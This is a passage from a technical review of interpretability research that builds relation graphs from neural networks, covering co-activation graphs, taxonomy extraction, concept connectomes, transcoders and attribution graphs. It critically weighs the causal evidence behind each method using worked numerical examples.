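If rankings were random, the chance of at least two passes would be about 5% with 100 photographs of a relation and about 86% with 1,000. Real rankings aren't random, and chance passes are probably even more likely for "person has a hand", because both concepts rank high in many kinds of photograph. A pass rate would be more informative than a count, especially alongside the pass rate on photographs that don't show the relation.

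Researchers who name single units from background knowledge already make comparisons like this. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reserves 20% of its web images for a statistical test of each name. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) lists a unit that was active on 100% of bathtub pictures and 52% of other pictures. The name is still reasonable because the unit's median activation was 4.79 for bathtubs and 0.05 for the rest. But if you knew only that the unit was active, you could infer little about whether the picture contained a bathtub.

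Unrelated pictures would provide a baseline for the concepts. Testing the relation itself requires pictures in which both objects are present but arranged differently, such as a bicycle frame with its wheels lying beside it. The possible results would mean different things:

| Result when the wheels are detached | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "Wheel" and "bicycle" are as active as before | The original test detected presence and gives no support for "part of" |
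| "Wheel" stays active and "bicycle" weakens | The bicycle units depend on how the wheels are arranged |
| Both weaken | The units may need a familiar-looking picture |
| Neither changes, but the score for "riding a bike" falls | The network uses the arrangement somewhere other than in these units |

The second result would be the best evidence for a link between the two nodes, though "attached to" or "at the bottom of" would describe that link just as well as "part of" does.

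*Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) applies a control of this kind to models that answer questions about pictures. To test "left of", researchers compared a picture showing that relation with a neutral one, in which the same two shapes were placed one above the other. The picture with the relation supported the correct answer more strongly in 97.8% of comparisons. In these simple drawings, the models therefore responded to the arrangement as well as to the objects.

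More realistic pictures gave a less encouraging result. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, prepared 355 pairs of construction scenes with the same worker and excavator, close together in one picture and far apart in the other. There were also versions without the worker. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to classify each scene as hazardous or safe. Zhou describes a model's score for "hazardous" as

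score = b + Δ × r + noise

where r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if the worker is far away. The model answers "hazardous" when the score is above zero. If b is 2 and Δ is 1, a near scene scores about 3 and a far scene about 2. The relation moves the score in the right direction, but the answer is "hazardous" both times.

A simple classifier trained on the models' activations ranked a random near scene above a random far one 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL, so both models encoded distance. Near scenes also got higher hazard scores than the matching far scenes in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. But Qwen still classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified 100% of them that way. Removing the worker cut Qwen's rate to 11%. Zhou estimates that the worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen and 3.2 times as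 much in InternVL.

A graph of these models could correctly include the link "worker near excavator" for a near scene. A reader would take this link as the reason for the warning, but the model would probably have given the same warning if the worker had been at a safe distance. The encoded relation was still useful. When Zhou made the decision depend on it, Qwen correctly cleared 58% of safe scenes instead of 36% and detected the same share of hazards.

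A relation may also be represented outside the units for its two concepts. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped internal activations between pictures of coloured squares so that only information about the squares' order changed. Swapping the activations at the squares' positions did not reliably change the model's answer. The paper concludes that the vision part of the model spreads information about order across the background. A test that only checks whether both object units are active would miss this information.

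### Limits and uses of the lookup

Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo acknowledge that exact name matching misses synonyms and slightly broader or narrower terms. They also acknowledge that every later stage depends on Network Dissection, which can only use concepts that people labelled in the Broden images, and suggest trying concept activation vectors or CLIP-Dissect instead. The thesis notes that CSKG and Visual Genome, as general-purpose sources, may lack the relations needed in a specialised field such as health.

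There is still a good case for using the method to generate hypotheses. It expresses relations in words without training another model to imitate the network. Anyone can trace a relation back to the two concepts and the database entry behind it. Researchers can replace the knowledge graph or the test photographs separately, so they could add the missing control without changing the lookup. The method also discards most of the relations it proposes, which is better than presenting all 30 common-sense facts about a photograph as an explanation. I would treat the remaining relations as a shortlist to test in experiments on the network.

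### Stronger tests of database relations

An earlier method, *HOLMES* (2024), tests "part of" relations by covering a part of an object in a photograph and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. To locate the parts, it takes a list of them for each class from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations, and trains a detector for each part on pictures from the web. Covering a single part roughly halved the confidence on average. This is much better evidence than joint activity that the classifier uses the region containing the part. It doesn't establish that the classifier represents the region as a part of something. A fair comparison would also cover an equally large region elsewhere on the object.

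Different relations need different tests. Grandien and colleagues argue that in a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, an active specific concept should imply an active general one. If "poodle" is active on 100 pictures and "dog" on 95 of those, the implication holds 95% of the time. If "dog" is active on 1,000 pictures in total, the reverse implication holds only 9.5% of the time. The relation "a poodle is a dog" implies this asymmetry, but "poodle near dog" does not. The Visual Genome test applies the same rule to every relation and ignores direction.

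Biology offers an unusually clear case of database relations that a network seems not to have learned. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Sparse autoencoders gave 82,525 features, and 52% matched at least one entry across five biological databases. Kendiukhov ablated 50 of the well-matched features. The typical effect on the model's predictions was 2.36 times as large for genes in the matching entry as for other genes, which gives some causal support to many of the names these entries give the features.

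The relation "regulates" did much worse. TRRUST is a database of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, and the genes they control. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. For 92 of 100 genes, suppression changed at least one feature in the model. But the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested. Training the autoencoder on cells from more tissues raised this number to 5.

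Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which gene controls which. This conclusion calls for some caution because TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relations and an average of 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene. Still, a graph that copied its "regulates" links from TRRUST would probably misdescribe the model, even though most of those links would be biologically correct.

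Language models give a more positive result for "instance of" and "subclass of". Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, took examples of both relations from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org, and tested them by swapping activations in the language model Qwen3. For example, they copied part of the activations for "Australia" into a run about "Amsterdam". If that part carries the category, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country", but still answer "Netherlands" when the prompt is about which country Amsterdam is in.

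The researchers trained several methods to find the right part, then tested them on new subjects. For "instance of", the best method at a single layer of the larger model changed the category as intended in 53% of cases and preserved the other facts in 66%. Swapping across four neighbouring layers raised these figures to 58% and 76%. Sparse autoencoder features did worse, at 47% and 35%. Results for "subclass of" were generally weaker, with 54% and 59% for the best four-layer method.

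This is causal evidence that the model's answers about categories depend on activations that researchers can locate and change. It is also evidence against a graph in which "instance of" is a separate link, since changing the category often changed other facts. The researchers leave open whether the model mixes this information or their methods are too imprecise to separate it. Categories such as airports and currencies were easier to change cleanly than food or bodies of water, so an average score for "instance of" is a poor guide to any particular link.

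## Relations read from joint activity and position

A knowledge graph can only supply relations that someone has already written down. Researchers can also derive relations from the neural network by linking units that tend to be active together or patterns that keep the same spatial arrangement across images. Most systems of this kind date from 2017 to 2023 and explain image classifiers. These links describe the network's activity, but two units can be active together without either affecting the other.

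### The co-activation graph

Neuroscientists use functional graphs to link brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, applied the same idea to image classifiers. They ran test pictures through a network and recorded one activation per unit for each picture, taking the average where a unit responds at many positions. They then gave the link between every two units, in any layers, the weight

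w_ij = Spearman correlation between the activations of unit i and unit j

Spearman correlation compares how two units rank the same pictures by activation. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if they are reversed. The researchers kept only links with a correlation above 0.3. For MobileNetV2, which classified 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, this left 184,144 links among 4,012 units, or about 2.3% of the possible pairs. Only the output units have names, because each stands for a class such as "dog". The links have no direction and no stated relation.

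In the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, Horta (2023) acknowledges that the cut-off can bias the results. A higher cut-off would have disconnected some classes from the rest of the graph. The cut-off also discards every negative correlation, because the algorithms applied to the graph can't handle negative weights. So if one unit reliably switches off when another switches on, the graph doesn't link them, even though inhibition can matter as much as excitation.

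The Louvain algorithm divides such a graph into communities, which are groups of units with stronger links to one another than chance would produce. It looks for the division with the highest modularity:

Q = (1 / 2m) × Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m)

Here A_ij is the weight of the link between units i and j, k_i is the total weight of unit i's links, and m is the total weight of all links in the graph. The sum covers all ordered pairs within a community, including each unit paired with itself. Suppose four units have only two links, a–b and c–d, each with weight 1. Dividing the units into those two pairs gives Q = 0.5, and putting all four in one community gives Q = 0.

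In MobileNetV2's graph, the algorithm put the four vehicle classes in one community, deer, dogs and horses in another, and frogs, birds and cats in a third. Changing one setting merged the two animal communities. Nobody had given the network the categories "animal" and "vehicle". Horta repeated the analysis on an untrained copy, where every community mixed animals with vehicles and the modularity fell from 0.489 to 0.22. This control suggests that the grouping depends on what the network learned and not only on which pictures look alike.

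Horta also ran interventions on the networks, including one that switched on the hidden units most correlated with a class. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, seven units in one layer were enough to produce the expected answer for all ten classes. For handwritten digits, the network gave the expected answer 80% of the time. A comparison with seven randomly chosen units would make these results more convincing.

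Another experiment removed units one at a time in order of PageRank, a score that is high for units with strong links to other high-scoring units:

PR(i) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ A_ij PR(j) / D(j)

The sum is over the neighbours of unit i, D(j) is the total weight of unit j's links, N is the number of units, and d is a constant, typically 0.85. On all three datasets, removing the highest-scoring units first made accuracy drop sharply, while removing the lowest-scoring units first preserved it for longer. The simpler measure D gave inconsistent results, and on Fashion-MNIST, removing units with low D reduced accuracy more than removing units with high D.

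So a unit's place in the graph is related to its importance, at least by one of the two measures. But these experiments test units, not the links between them. Horta's analysis of mistakes has a similar limitation. Pairs of classes that shared more neighbours in the graph were also confused more often, with a correlation of 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothes. Horta suggests that the shared units may cause the mistakes. But visual similarity between classes, such as shirts and pullovers, could also explain both the shared units and the confusion.

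### Two units with a common cause

A small invented example shows how far correlation and influence can diverge. A "water" unit feeds two others, with boat = 2 × water and gull = 3 × water:

| Picture | Water | Boat | Gull | Gull after removing boat | Gull after removing water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

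The boat and gull units rank the pictures identically, so their correlation is 1. But setting the boat unit to zero doesn't change the gull unit. A co-activation graph would contain three links of equal weight, and only the two from "water" would represent something the network computes.

This must happen often in real co-activation graphs. In an ordinary image classifier, hidden units in the same layer don't pass values to one another, so a link between two of them can only come from shared inputs or from regularities in the pictures. The opposite error is also possible, because a unit with the same activation on every test picture has no correlation with anything, but removing it could change every answer.

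The common cause may also lie in the training data. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe a dataset in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A network that has learned only to recognise the direction of the lines can still get a high concept activation score for colour. The remedy is to change the colour and measure the effect:

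effect of a concept = average output with the concept present − average output with it absent

If the average score for "vertical" is 0.9 for red lines and still 0.9 after someone recolours them green, the effect of colour is 0.

### A taxonomy of the classes

Correlations alone don't supply a symbolic relation. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, derived "is a" from them in three steps. They turned each node of a co-activation graph into a list of numbers, so that nodes with similar links got similar lists. They then merged the two closest classes, and went on merging the closest groups until they had a single tree. Finally, they named the groups with terms from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The fit between a group c and a term t is

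F(c, t) = 2 × N_ct / (N_c + N_t)

where N_ct is the number of classes in the group that the term covers, N_c is the size of the group, and N_t is the number of classes the term covers in the whole dataset. Take a group of two dog classes and two cat classes, in a dataset with no other animals. "Dog" scores 4/6, or 0.67, and "animal" scores 8/8, so the group becomes "animal" and the tree now states that a dog is an animal.

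To evaluate a tree, the researchers compared its links with WordNet's, again using an F-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The thesis gives the best result for each network:

| Network | CIFAR-100, direct links | CIFAR-100, direct and indirect | ImageNet, direct links | ImageNet, direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
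| ResNet (18 or 152 layers) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ResNet taught the hierarchy | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

An untrained network scores above 0.2 on direct links, probably because the method picks the WordNet terms that best fit whatever groups it finds. The large gap between trained and untrained networks is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

These scores measure agreement with WordNet, not faithfulness to the network. In VGG-16's tree, "plant" came under "amphibian". Like CLIP's link from "pool" to billiards, this could still accurately describe the network, perhaps because many frogs sit among leaves.

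### From shared activity to a sentence with "because"

Horta's thesis also uses the graph to explain in words the network's individual mistakes. The experiment used CUB-200, a set of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, and a version of VGG-16 that identified the species with 86% accuracy. Horta added a node for each picture and linked it to the units that were unusually active on it. Other nodes represented attributes such as "blue upperparts" and were linked to the training pictures that annotators had marked with them. A knowledge base called WhatBird supplied the usual attributes of each species.

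A new picture has no annotations, so the system has to guess its attributes. It does this by link prediction, which estimates how likely a missing link is from the links already in the graph. The method follows random walks that start at the new picture and pass through its active units to training pictures and their attributes:

Link(i, a) = personalised PageRank(i, a) / global PageRank(a)

The numerator measures how easily walks from picture i reach attribute a. The denominator corrects for common attributes, which matters because the dataset has 1,443 mainly brown birds and only 27 mainly pink ones. For example, suppose brown has a personalised score of 0.006 and a global score of 0.004, while blue has a personalised score of 0.004 and a global score of 0.001. The ratio is 1.5 for brown and 4 for blue, so the system chooses blue.

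Horta tested these guesses as choices between two values, where chance is 50%. Average accuracy ranged from 77% for bill shape to 83% for the colour of the underparts. Accuracy also varied by pair, with 99% for pink against white underparts but only 45% for purple against pink.

One explanation concerns a Black Footed Albatross that the network labelled a Blue Jay. According to WhatBird, the two species differ in all five attributes the system considers. Link prediction gave the pictured bird a blue primary colour, blue upperparts and white underparts, which match the jay. It also gave the bird a hooked bill and a brown nape, which match the albatross, so the system dropped those two. The factual sentence attributes the mistake to the network having "identified blue as value for primary color" instead of brown, and lists the other two colours in the same way. The counterfactual sentence states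 that if all three had been brown, the picture "would more likely be classified as a Black Footed Albatross".

The evidence for the word "because" is weak. Horta removed the class nodes before running link prediction so that the predictions wouldn't depend on outside facts about the species, so nothing in the calculation connects "blue" with the score for "Blue Jay". The calculation indicates that the network's activations contain information about the colour, but the template presents the colour as the cause. The explanations can also include only four colours and a bill shape, so they would never show that the network had responded to the sea.

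Horta checked the sentences by looking at the pictures, which tests whether the bird looks blue. An image classifier can't take a sentence as input, so Horta and colleagues also used image generators to repaint misclassified birds as the counterfactuals described. The changes affected the classifications less than they had expected. Horta suggests this was because the image quality was poor and it was difficult to change several attributes at once, but one would also expect a small effect if colour was not the main cause. Horta and Mileo call their results preliminary in *Generating Local Textual Explanations for CNNs* (2022), the published account of the method.

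### Links that record position

Averaging each unit's response over the whole picture discards the arrangement of its parts, so a co-activation graph can't express "above" or "left of". An older design, which first appeared in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), keeps that information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, start from the fact that a single unit may respond to several parts of an object, such as a horse's head and its neck. They split each unit's responses into part patterns, which become the nodes. A link joins patterns in neighbouring layers that are active together and keep a stable displacement:

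expected position of a pattern = position of the linked pattern + usual displacement

If a horse's ear is usually 5 steps left of its face and 10 steps above it, then when the face is at (40, 50), the ear should be near (35, 60), where the second number is height. The method assigns responses near that point to the "ear" node and treats responses that fit no pattern as noise. It learns the graph without part labels, working from the top layer down and alternating between assigning responses to nodes and updating the displacements. The nodes consistently picked out the same part across pictures, and they located named parts better than other methods did from very few labelled examples.

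That is good evidence for the nodes. The links are harder to interpret. Ears keep a stable position relative to faces on real horses, so an ear detector and a face detector would show the same regularity even if they never interacted. The method also deliberately leaves out textures, which have no stable position, even though a classifier may rely on them.

### A graph network that imitates the classifier

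Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, went further and trained a second network to reason over the graph. Their structural concept graph has a node for each of a class's most important visual concepts, such as the wheels and ladder of a fire engine. Their examples use four concepts per class. They found the concepts with a version of ACE restricted to the parts of the picture that mattered to the class. For each picture, the system builds one graph per candidate class because it has to consider how well the picture fits each one.

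Links run in both directions between all the concepts. Each starts with the coordinates of its two ends, [x_j, y_j, x_i, y_i], and has a trainable dependency, e_ji, which differs between classes. At every step, the graph network updates a concept's description f_i from its neighbours:

new f_i = W1 f_i + Σ W3 [e_ji W2 f_j, position of link ji]

The W terms are learned weights, and the brackets join two lists of numbers. A final stage combines the graphs for all classes into a prediction. Training minimises the sum of the absolute differences between this prediction and the original classifier's. If the classifier gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the imitator gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The researchers also masked concepts at random, so the imitator also had to match the classifier on some altered pictures.

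Ge and colleagues describe the two networks' predictions for a school bus as nearly identical. In another example, both networks misclassified a fire engine as an ambulance. They give no overall rate of agreement, so it is hard to judge how well the imitation works in general.

Their correction experiment is more persuasive. They took 119 pictures that Xception, an image classifier, had misclassified, and used the imitator to find the concepts that counted against the right answer. They then replaced the patches showing those concepts with better examples from other pictures of the correct class. Only 5 pictures remained misclassified, compared with 117 when they used random patches and 115 when they replaced concepts that were already good. The imitator had clearly found regions that mattered to Xception. But a convincing new patch adds evidence for the right class, so it may correct a mistake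 that the old patch didn't cause. The experiment also changes nodes, and a simpler ranking of patches without any links might work as well.

To test the links, the researchers moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, and the contribution scores of the links to the wheels fell. These are the imitator's scores, though, and the more important question is whether the arrangement affects Xception in the same way.

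A test with pictures of toy vehicles gives better evidence about structure. The researchers trained a classifier on buses, military vehicles and tanks, with each class in a single pose, and tested it on all three poses. Accuracy was 50%. In most of the mistakes, the imitator's concepts supported the right class but its spatial links counted against that class, which suggested that pose was the problem. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in varied poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose made no difference. This confirmed the diagnosis, though the researchers had built the fault into the training data themselves.

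### Why a good imitator can be a poor explanation

Suppose a classifier recognises fire engines only by their red paint, and an imitator recognises them only by their ladders. If every fire engine in the test set is red and has a ladder, and nothing else in the set is red or has a ladder, the two networks agree on every picture. They would disagree on a white fire engine with a ladder, which only the imitator would recognise, but adding more pictures like those in the test set would not reveal this difference.

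Ge and colleagues' imitator is less independent than that, because the classifier itself computes the descriptions of the patches. The two can still process these descriptions differently, since the imitator receives the coordinates of every concept as input and may learn to compare those coordinates even if the classifier never does.

Reading e_ji as the strength of a dependency is also a problem, because e_ji appears in the formula only multiplied by W2. Doubling every e_ji and halving W2 leaves all the outputs unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. Training therefore can't determine the absolute size or the sign of a dependency. The contribution scores avoid this problem because they use the imitator's whole calculation, but they still describe the imitator rather than the network it imitates.

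### What later work kept and replaced

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, kept the structural concept graph but used it to change the classifier. People edited the graphs for three easily confused aircraft carriers, for example by replacing a background concept with the ship's island, the tower on its deck. The researchers then trained the classifier to follow a graph network built on the edited graphs. Accuracy on the three classes rose from 0.69, 0.71 and 0.59 to 0.74, 0.76 and 0.66, while unedited graphs brought no improvement. With 70 test pictures per class, each gain is only about three to five pictures. Even a larger gain would not show that the original graphs were faithful, because this procedure makes the network fit the graph.

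Correlation graphs have stayed in use longer. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) applied them to networks that choose actions, keeping both PageRank and the Louvain algorithm. They replaced the class labels with the results of a model checker, a program that determines exactly whether a system can reach an unsafe state. Researchers also draw similar graphs for language models, linking sparse autoencoder features that occur together.

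*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) combines correlation with a measure of influence. For each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, it links each of 4,096 units to the 20 others with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, and divides the result into communities. It then computes

K = C_outᵀ J C_in

where J contains the gradient of every output of a step with respect to every input, and the C matrices group the units into their communities. K estimates how much a small change in one community would alter another. Correlation still decides which units belong together, but gradients now measure the links between groups. In the water example, the gradient of the gull unit with respect to the boat unit is 0, even though their correlation is 1.

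## Relations measured as influence inside the network

A graph built from measured influence would leave out misleading links such as the one between the boat and gull units, which is its main advantage over a graph built from correlations. But influence is harder to measure between two concepts than between two units, because a network may spread one concept over many units and mix several concepts in each unit.

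### Influence between visual concepts

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds such graphs for image classifiers without labelled concepts. The method starts with 50 pictures of one class. At the highest layer under study, a clustering algorithm divides each picture into regions with similar activations. It then subdivides each region using the activations of the next layer down, and so on down to the lowest layer. In the classifier VGG16, the average region covered 46.8% of the picture in the highest of four layers and 3.5% in the lowest.

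Each region then goes through the network with the rest of the picture set to zero, so that its surroundings can't affect the result. A second round of clustering groups similar regions from all 50 pictures. The centre of each cluster is a concept and becomes a node. People decide what the concept represents by looking at the regions in its cluster.

To link an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a concept activation vector for the earlier concept. They then measure whether a small step along this vector brings a region closer to the later concept:

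S = −∇‖f(z) − q‖ · v

Here z is the region's activations in the earlier layer, f(z) is the later layer's response to them, q is the centre of the later concept, and v is the vector for the earlier concept. The double bars stand for distance. Suppose the later layer copies the earlier layer and f(z) − q is (3, 4), so the distance is 5. The gradient of the distance is (0.6, 0.8). If v is (−1, 0), then S = 0.6, and the step reduces the distance.

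The paper explains a positive score this way, but its printed formula and pseudocode omit the minus sign. Without it, S would be −0.6 here, and a positive score would mean that the step moved the region away.

The weight of the link is a fraction, like the class scores of Kim and colleagues:

weight = regions of the later concept with S above 0 / all regions of the later concept

Kowal and colleagues apply the same significance test against the neutral value of 0.5. The weight measures how consistent an effect is, regardless of its size, so a tiny push on every region scores 1 and a large push on half of them scores 0.5. The drawings use darker lines for higher weights, which can mislead. A weight of 0.1 would appear as a faint line, even though it would mean that the earlier concept pushes nine regions in ten away from the later one.

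For the class "tow truck", the researchers drew a graph of every convolutional layer in VGG16. In the eighth layer, wheels and patches of asphalt are separate concepts, both linked to a ninth-layer concept that looks like a wheel on the road. The people who described the ninth-layer regions supplied the word "on". The links only mean that a step towards wheels, or towards asphalt, tends to bring a region closer to that concept. In the last convolutional layer, one concept shows tow trucks and another shows background, including roads, trees, people and the towed car. Both strongly influence the class score, so the classifier seems to rely partly on the scene.

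Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by suppressing them. For 50 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they picked one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, in all five models they tested. This is some evidence that the concepts matter, but random directions are a weak baseline. The centre of almost any cluster points towards typical activations, so subtracting it may reduce accuracy whatever the cluster represents. Concepts from other classes would be a fairer comparison.

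For the links, the researchers averaged the weights along each path from a concept to the class, then averaged over all paths. If one path has weights 0.6 and 1.0 and another has 0.4 and 0.8, the path strength is 0.7. They compared this strength with the total class score that the network gives the concept's regions when given them alone. The paper plots a positive correlation between the two but doesn't give a coefficient. The result suggests that the software used the intended sign for the weights, since reversed weights would probably have produced a negative correlation.

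But the comparison doesn't test any particular link. A concept's regions could score highly for "tow truck" even if half the links above it were wrong. The direct test would suppress the wheels in the eighth layer and measure the effect on "wheel on the road" in the ninth.

Later vision work has moved towards single pictures and larger vocabularies. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from one picture and links units across layers if one depends on the other and they have similar meanings. It finds a separate circuit, or connected subgraph, for each concept in the picture. Requiring similar meanings should make circuits easier to name, but it might exclude links the network uses between dissimilar concepts, such as InceptionV1's link from car to dog.

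Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in vision transformers with a system that draws on 16,000 visual concepts. They also edited concepts in a model for WaterBirds, a dataset in which most birds appear against a typical background, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The edits raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures by 48.2%. This is good evidence that the edited concepts affect the model's answers, but it doesn't test individual links.

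### Transcoders

Researchers have done the most detailed work of this kind on language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. It is hard to trace a concept through an MLP because its units respond to many unrelated things.

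A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for an MLP. Where a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few features at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

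a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

In these formulas, x_ℓ is the input at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The W terms are learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as in a sparse autoencoder.

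Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of test cases. They tested only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy predictions wouldn't inflate the figure. The transcoder is still trained to imitate the original, like the graph network that Ge and colleagues trained to copy Xception. It has to match the original at every layer, not only in the final answer, so it is more likely to work in a similar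 way, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how the model produced one output for one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the imitation for that prompt. They add back the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs, and each piece of this difference becomes an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at their values from the original run. The corrected imitation then gives exactly the same output as the original model. This match is not evidence that the imitation is faithful, because the correction would produce it for any transcoder, even a poor one.

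The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. A link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the gradient of t's input with respect to s, with attention and the other nonlinear steps held fixed. This is an activation-times-gradient score. A feature's total input is the sum of the links that enter it. For example, suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives these contributions:

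| Source | Activation | Gradient | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.3 |
| Total input | | | 2.0 |

The first row supports only the claim that the "Texas" feature raised the input to "say Austin" by 1.5 on this prompt. On another prompt, the same feature might be inactive and contribute nothing.

A short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each link, divide it by the total for the node it enters, and multiply these shares along each path. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half the input to the output, that path has an influence of 0.2. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. Pruning typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and links by a factor of about 500, while losing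 about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes, mostly by hand.

Error nodes have no incoming links, so influence can't be traced back past them. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", only 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens, and the other 39% starts at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share traced to tokens was 37%.

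### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it could have worked out the state first.

In the graph, "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features raise a group of "say a capital" features, which make the model name some capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise "say Austin". A shortcut also skips the intermediate step, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

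To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one supernode at a time in the original model:

| Inhibited supernode | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, while "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while "Texas" hardly changes | – |
| Say a capital | – | Words that aren't capitals |

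They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which "California" features were active. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and switched on those "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised connection between Dallas and Austin would not explain this answer, so the swap is strong evidence for the second step.

The drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is weaker evidence than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues explain that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct links, because the experiment holds attention fixed and applies the same weights that produced the graph. Effects further along a path are a stronger test. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes to the model's answer, which don't depend on the transcoder's description of the result.

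Setting features to zero, as in an ordinary ablation, often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value. This shows that the features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed in the original run.

In a broader test on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used ordinary ablation on every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, which supports the graphs' ranking of influences fairly well. But the comparison used absolute values, so it couldn't detect a link with the wrong sign. Predictions also got much worse several layers after an intervention, as small differences between the imitation and the original accumulated.

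Some evidence suggests that the two steps aren't specific to Claude. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), which presents a system that also describes such graphs automatically, reports that earlier work found very similar steps in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That work used the model's own MLP units rather than a transcoder, so the two-step pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

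### When gradients and ablations disagree

Researchers use gradients mainly because they are cheap. One backward pass through the network scores every unit's effect on an output, while ablation needs a new run for each unit. But a gradient can miss a large effect if a unit along the path is saturated, meaning that it has reached its maximum. Take two invented steps, in which the "Texas" unit can't exceed 1:

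Texas = min(1, 2 × Dallas)

Austin = 4 × Texas

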